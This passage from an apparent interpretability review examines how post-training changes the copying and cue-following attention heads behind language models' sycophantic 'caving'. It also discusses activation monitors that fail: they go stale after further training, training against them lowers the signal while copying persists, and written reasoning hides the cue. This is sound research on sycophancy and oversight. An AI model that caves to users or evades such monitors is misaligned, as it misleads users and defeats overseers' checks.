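Without the chat template, the tuned models claim experience more often than the base models do. With the template, their rate is 1%, compared with 5.5% for the base models in plain text. Someone who compared only those two rates would conclude that post-training had largely suppressed the claims. The template lowered these claims and raised disclaimers in all eight tuned models. This pattern is what one would expect if training had made a suppressor, or a change in earlier layers, depend on the chat format. Caving doesn't follow this pattern in the four models where tuning reduced caving in plain text.

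In the same table, disclaimers rise by 24 points from training, measured in plain text, and by another 17 points when the template is added to the tuned model. Maczan did not run the base models in chat format, so it is unclear whether the template would also raise disclaimers in a base model or works only because the tuned model has learned what the markers mean.

Maczan also calculated a direction in the residual stream from the difference between activations when a model was making a disclaimer and when it wasn't. Adding this direction to three tuned models without the template raised their disclaimer rates to or above the rates with it. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the rate rose from 52% to 75%, the same as in chat format. This is weaker evidence about the template than it seems, because a direction defined by disclaimers should produce disclaimers whatever the template does internally.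 The vector that made the Llama base model follow cues is more informative, because the researchers calculated it from prompts that contained no cue.

This design could be used to test copying directly. Maczan cites a 2024 study, *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, as finding that the template changes how much models trust retrieved text. Quoting a document is more literal copying than picking a suggested letter, so head-level experiments on quoting would be useful.

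### Which explanation fits which kind of copying

The results favour a change upstream of the heads as the explanation for why cue-following appears in chat format. The base model's own heads produce it once a few dialogue turns or one added vector change their input. None of these experiments required human feedback, or even training data about cues, so preference training can't be the only source of this behaviour.

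The fall in caving in plain text is harder to explain. It occurs in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models, and the format results show only that its cause does not depend on role markers. The weight copies don't identify the cause either, because Gupta and colleagues made them in a Tulu-3 checkpoint and in Gemma-2-2B, not in any of these four models. Training could have partly weakened the cue-following heads in these models. Putting a tuned model's heads into its base model would test this better in plain text than it did in chat format, because the base models can answer in plain text.

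The format comparisons barely test literal copying. The evidence from Bajaj and colleagues against wholesale removal of induction heads comes only from unformatted prompts. It doesn't show whether the same heads copy equally well when the last token before the answer is an assistant marker, as it is in nearly every conversation with an assistant.

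## What each answer means for reliability

Two models that give the same answers now can fail differently later if one has lost its copying heads and the other only suppresses them. The difference may appear when a prompt has an unfamiliar format, when someone trains the model further, or when a developer relies on internal signals to detect unwanted copying. Researchers have tested only some of each explanation's implications, mostly in small models trained without human feedback.

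### How unwanted copying could come back

If RLHF removes copying, so that the assistant's heads no longer copy on any input, the assistant should both resist a user's mistake and misquote documents, whatever the format. Copying could return only if further training rebuilt it. In the worked example, removal cut the head's output strength from 10 to 1, and training would have to raise it back to 6.25 for B to equal C.

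Downstream suppression works only while the suppressor responds. If an unfamiliar format fails to trigger it, B's logit returns to 8 without any training. Further training could also weaken the suppressor, since a new dataset may contain nothing that rewards keeping it. B's logit equals C's once the suppressor has lost 58% of its strength.

An upstream change has much the same weakness, because the head attends elsewhere only while earlier layers supply the altered inputs. In this example, B ties when the head's attention to it recovers from 0.08 to 0.5. For that to happen, B's matching score must regain 2.4 of the 3.8 that post-training removed.

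These thresholds are in different units, so they don't show which protection is most fragile. But earlier layers feed many heads, so fine-tuning that changes them for another purpose could also shift a copying head's attention.

All of this is inferred from the definitions. The closest test of the format prediction compared chat format with plain text, and caving did not generally return when role markers were removed from the tuned models' input. But plain text is familiar to every model from pretraining. Another developer's role markers, or a conversation pasted into a data file, would be a harder test.

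### Wrappers around an old ability

The main evidence on further training comes from models whose abilities researchers chose. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used a tool to compile small programs directly into transformers' weights, and also trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on a new task and examined what had happened to the old ability.

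In one case the model could count how often one letter, say "a", occurs in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count "b" instead. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, the model can keep its old ability $C$ and add a small correction $g$:

$$g(C(x)) = C(x) + 2$$

This gives the right answer on every training string. On a string with five a's and one b, it gives seven.

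Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. When the old ability helped only through a coincidence like this one, they could often find specific neurons or layers in the second half of the model that seemed to implement $g$. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on data from the original task, was often enough to make the model do its old task again. They saw a similar revival in a language model trained on simple children's stories.

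A wrapper is closest to downstream suppression, since it acts on the output of an ability the model still has. But Jain and colleagues count an ability as present if a simple linear probe can read its result from some layer. That is a looser standard than requiring that a head still copies, so their finding that fine-tuning rarely deletes an ability doesn't directly apply to copying heads.

They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a task that seems unrelated. But the old ability was revived by fine-tuning on data where it was useful, so the result doesn't show that a seemingly unrelated task would have the same effect.

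For literal copying, this step may be short because copying often helps predict ordinary text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that at 31.7% of all positions in a standard pretraining dataset, the current token and the next one had already occurred as a pair in the same context, so an induction head could help there. Fine-tuning on almost any collection of documents would therefore train the model on a task where copying is useful.

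It is less clear whether the same is true of following a user's suggestion. In the closest experiment, about 200 examples without cues made a base model follow cues in chat format, but the experiment did not start with an assistant that had learned to resist cues.

### A copying circuit damaged and repaired

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, deliberately damaged a copying circuit in GPT-2 Small and then tried to restore it. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, which name-mover heads complete by copying a name.

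In one corrupted dataset, each sentence ended with a random name that did not appear earlier in the sentence. After three passes through this data, the model still gave "Mary" the highest logit in a test sentence, at 21.70, but "Elizabeth" had reached 21.40 and "Melissa" 21.34. The name movers had stopped copying, which Chhabra and colleagues trace to earlier heads that normally steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. After the corrupted training, these heads steered it away from both names.

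So the apparent loss of a copying head was at least partly due to an upstream change. Transplanting the trained name movers into the original model would show whether their weights had changed too.

A second dataset always ended in the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Before training, the right name's logit was on average 3.55 higher than the repeated name's, but after five passes through the data it was 11.06 lower. One name mover now raised the logit of the repeated name and lowered that of the right one. A head that normally suppresses the right name now suppressed the repeated one instead.

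When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the damaged models on correct sentences, performance recovered within a few passes. The same name mover copied the right name again, more strongly than before the damage. They found a similar pattern of damage and recovery in a second circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to complete texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

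Fine-tuning can therefore stop a head from copying without stopping it permanently. But both the damage and the repair used data aimed at one narrow task, whereas developers usually train an assistant on mixed data. The speed of recovery is also weak evidence of which change took place, since a head with altered weights might recover as fast as one with altered inputs.

Further training can also strengthen both the copying heads and the heads that counteract them. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the undamaged model on correct sentences, the right name's lead grew from 3.55 to 11.56 logits in three passes. The name movers, which copy the right name, became stronger, and so did the heads that suppress it, even though they work against the task.

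### Would removal last?

An experiment by Şahin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that removal is the most dependable of the three changes. While pretraining a model with 160 million parameters, they reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score went above 0.3. The model grew new induction heads and ended up with about three times as many heads scoring above 0.25 as a model trained without resets.

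They also tried resetting the optimizer's running averages of past updates for those heads. Training then got stuck, and every head's prefix-matching score rose. In both versions, copying still helped the model predict the text, and the model kept moving back towards a copying circuit.

A further experiment suggests why regrowth is easy. Şahin and colleagues took an untrained model with a billion parameters and inserted the output of one layer from a partly trained copy. That output encoded which token came before each position. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it means some random heads already have some tendency to match when they receive the right information. An assistant that had lost its induction heads but kept its previous-token heads would start with the same advantage.

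It isn't clear how far this applies after RLHF. Jain and colleagues report that fine-tuning often uses a learning rate one to three orders of magnitude lower than pretraining, so regrowth could be much slower or might not happen at all. A short fine-tuning run on conversations may also reward copying less than pretraining on a large body of web text does.

Şahin and colleagues had to change what the model learned from to keep copying weak throughout training. Their method, Hapax, leaves out of the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. Only one of the 128 heads in the resulting model ever scored above 0.8, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Early in training, at step 5,000, the Hapax model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a control model whose loss left out the same number of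 tokens, chosen at random. The reduction therefore came from removing the training signal for copying, which a developer would restore by later fine-tuning on ordinary text.

### Watching the heads while the model runs

A monitor could measure activity in the copying heads during a conversation and raise an alarm when they become active. How useful this is depends on which change post-training made. The table shows, for the worked example, what the monitor would measure while the protection works and after it has failed.

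| What post-training changed | Attention to B, before and after failure | Head's contribution to B's logit, before and after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Output strength falls (removal) | 0.8, then 0.8 | 0.8, then 8 |
| Later component subtracts 7.2 (downstream suppression) | 0.8, then 0.8 | 8, then 8 |
| Earlier layers lower the attention (upstream change) | 0.08, then 0.8 | 0.8, then 8 |

The attention reading reveals the failure only after an upstream change. Measuring the head's contribution reveals it after either an upstream change or removal. Under downstream suppression, neither reading changes because the copying head's behavior stays the same, so the monitor would have to measure the suppressor.

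Gupta and colleagues tested a monitor for cue-following that measures how much one or a few heads attend to the letter of the cued option. In five models, 91% to 99.5% of the time, a random question on which the model followed the cue scored higher than a random question on which it did not. The result also held for two types of cue that they had not used to choose the heads, though they checked this only in Gemma-2-2B.

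These figures overstate how well the monitor works, because it partly detects the answer the model is about to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on two heads the researchers found by patching scored 86.9%, while a probe on randomly chosen heads scored 86.8%.

A monitor can also go out of date when the model is trained further. Gupta and colleagues picked the head that attended most to the cue in each of 15 checkpoints and found that its attention had a correlation of 0.96 with caving, mostly because of the difference between base and post-trained models. When they instead picked the head once, in the base model, and followed it through ten checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. In OLMo-2-7B, the reader heads' total attention to the text of the cue fell slightly during the last training stage, while caving rose by about six percentage points.

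The number of shared attention heads is not enough to predict how often a model will agree with false claims. Pandey's two 70B assistants had nearly the same number of these heads but agreed with false claims at very different rates.

Training directly against such a signal can lower it without removing the copying. Şahin and colleagues added a penalty on prefix-matching scores to the training loss. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the prefix-matching pattern on those sequences but kept copying in natural text. When they computed it on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to read the same information from the neighbouring position, which the score doesn't measure.

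Monitoring the model's written reasoning is not dependable either. Gupta and colleagues searched for keywords in 109 pieces of reasoning that ended in the cued wrong answer to a knowledge question. The search flagged two, but neither mentioned the cue.

### What losing the heads would cost

An assistant without copying heads would be worse at learning rules from examples in the prompt, as well as at quoting. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples of a pattern and asked it to label a new case. The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn the rule from the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, where guessing gives 50%.

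| Pattern | All heads on | 1% top induction heads off | 1% random heads off | 3% top induction heads off | 3% random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit then animal, or furniture then profession | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

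Switching off about ten heads, one percent of this model's total, nearly wiped out what the model had learned about repetition from the examples. Its performance on the word pairs held up until about thirty heads were off. No test pair shared its words with the examples, so the heads evidently help with looser matching as well as with exact repeats.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads on but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar earlier. Blocking this attention in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on repetition to 58.7%, so most of the damage from switching the heads off comes from losing this attention pattern. On ordinary language tasks, the model benefited little from examples in the prompt when the heads were switched off.

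But sudden ablation probably overstates how much removal would hurt performance. The rest of the model can't adapt to ablation, whereas training that weakened the copying heads could strengthen other parts of the model to take their place. The Hapax model is a useful comparison because it never had many strong induction heads. The table gives its accuracy on some of the tasks that Şahin and colleagues tested, with five examples in the prompt.

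| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five listed words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Find the person named in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Answer a question from a passage | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| Turn a verb into the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |

The Hapax model is much worse than the ordinary model at the first three tasks, which require taking the answer from the prompt. It is better at the last two, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer, but over 34 tasks of this second kind it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. A model can therefore learn a rule from examples without much literal copying, at least at this size and when it is trained that way from the start.

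This narrows the argument that RLHF leaves copying circuits in place, but the main part still holds. The chat models that researchers have tested still rely on retrieval heads to take answers from documents, a task people often give assistants.

The damage can also extend to prompts without a cue. Gupta and colleagues found that ablating one head in OLMo-2-7B lowered caving from 58% to 48%, but also lowered accuracy on uncued questions from 100% to 83%. The 17-point loss in accuracy was larger than the 10-point reduction in caving.

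### Turning down attention to the cue

A gentler alternative is to leave the heads alone and reduce how much they attend to the cue. Gupta and colleagues did this while the model was running, with a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the cue's weight before the head's attention shares are rescaled to add up to one. If a head gives the cue a share $a$ of its attention, the new share is

$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{\lambda a + 1 - a}$$

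With $\lambda = 0.1$, a share of 0.5 falls to about 0.09. The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-2B when the user said "I think the answer is" and named an option.

| | Normal attention | $\lambda = 0.1$ | Cue has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is wrong: model picks the user's option | 84% | 31% | 14% |
| User is right: model answers correctly | 98% | 67% | 57% |

(The last column comes from runs without the cue in the first row and with $\lambda = 0$ in the second.)

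Scaling removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added, and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 40 questions for each kind of cue, the figures were 85% and 60%. The intervention reduces the user's influence on the model's answers, whether or not the user is right.

How bad this is depends on how often users are right. When the user is wrong, Gemma with normal attention is right at most 16% of the time. Combined with the 98% and 57% in the table, this means that following the user beats ignoring the user once users are right more often than a break-even rate somewhere between 50% and 58%. This estimate is rough because the two rows use different questions. Following the user could well help experts checking their own work, but probably not students guessing at an exam question.

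A better assistant would weigh how much the user is likely to know, but Gemma hardly does. When the cue began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", Gemma still picked the option it named on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without a cue.

Scaling also requires knowing where the cue is. In Gemma, one of the model's writer heads can help locate it. On questions with written answers, Gupta and colleagues hid the six tokens to which this head attended most, which restored the right answer 88% of the time. Hiding the exact tokens of the wrong suggestion restored it 87% of the time. When the prompt contained no cue, hiding the head's top six tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 84% on questions the model could already answer, about as much as hiding a random stretch of text did.

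### The cost of keeping the heads

Intact copying heads also do harm when no user is pushing for a wrong answer. In one test, Şahin and colleagues gave models five short texts labelled by sentiment and asked for the label of a sixth. The ordinary model got 64.6% right, but its accuracy fell to 2.7% when none of the five examples shared the sixth text's correct label. It had mostly been choosing among the labels in the prompt. The Hapax model scored 17.4% in the original test and 36.8% when the correct label was missing from the examples.

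Wrong labels in a prompt's examples are a more direct danger. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2024) describes attention heads in late layers that copy these labels, and calls them false induction heads. Such heads needn't be defective, since copying labels is useful when the examples are correct, as they usually are.

The heads that follow a user's suggestion also seem to take part in this. Gupta and colleagues chose eight heads using the other kinds of cue. Resetting them undid 93% of the errors caused by a wrongly labelled copy of the question in Llama-3.1-8B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Weakening these heads to stop a model from giving in to users might therefore also protect it against mislabelled examples, but would probably reduce the benefit of correct ones.

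Copying can also make a model repeat itself. Şahin and colleagues had another language model rate 100 continuations from each of their models, and it rated 84% of the ordinary model's as not fluent. In the examples they print, the ordinary model soon starts repeating itself, while the Hapax model continues the story. The ordinary model is a small base model, and larger assistants loop less, so the finding shows a general drawback of copying more than a current problem.

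### What a developer can check

Most developers who build on an assistant can't swap attention heads between it and its base model. They can still test whether the assistant reliably resists unwanted copying, even if they don't know which of the three changes produced that resistance.

The first check is to ask the same questions, with and without a cue, in every format the product might use, which could include normal chat, plain text, a conversation quoted inside a document and a format with different role markers. Testers need to measure accuracy without the cue first, because a model that can't do the task in some format will look safe there. If the model gives in to the cue more often in a format where its accuracy without the cue hasn't dropped, its resistance depends on the format.

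Whether the model reasons in writing before it answers also matters. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, such reasoning reduced Tulu-3 8B's caving from 84% to 10% on arithmetic but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Testing only arithmetic would suggest that written reasoning almost eliminates caving.

The second check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a few hundred ordinary examples that contain no cues, and then repeat the first check. Running it at several points during training would also show how quickly any change occurs. If caving comes back, the developer should expect the same in models that customers fine-tune. A fast return would not prove that the copying heads had stayed intact, because the damaged name movers also recovered quickly. If caving does not return after training on one benign dataset, the result is only mildly reassuring, since another dataset might reward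 copying more.

The third check is to test the model with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. If a new version follows both less often, by the same amount, it has become less responsive to suggestions, as Gemma did under attention scaling, and no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Correct suggestions backed by a reason, such as a quotation from a reliable source, are especially informative because a good assistant should still accept them.

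The same tests should include literal copying, such as quoting a clause from a contract or repeating an unusual surname, in each format and again after the benign fine-tuning. If the assistant gives in less often but also misquotes more often, the training may have damaged copying that users need.
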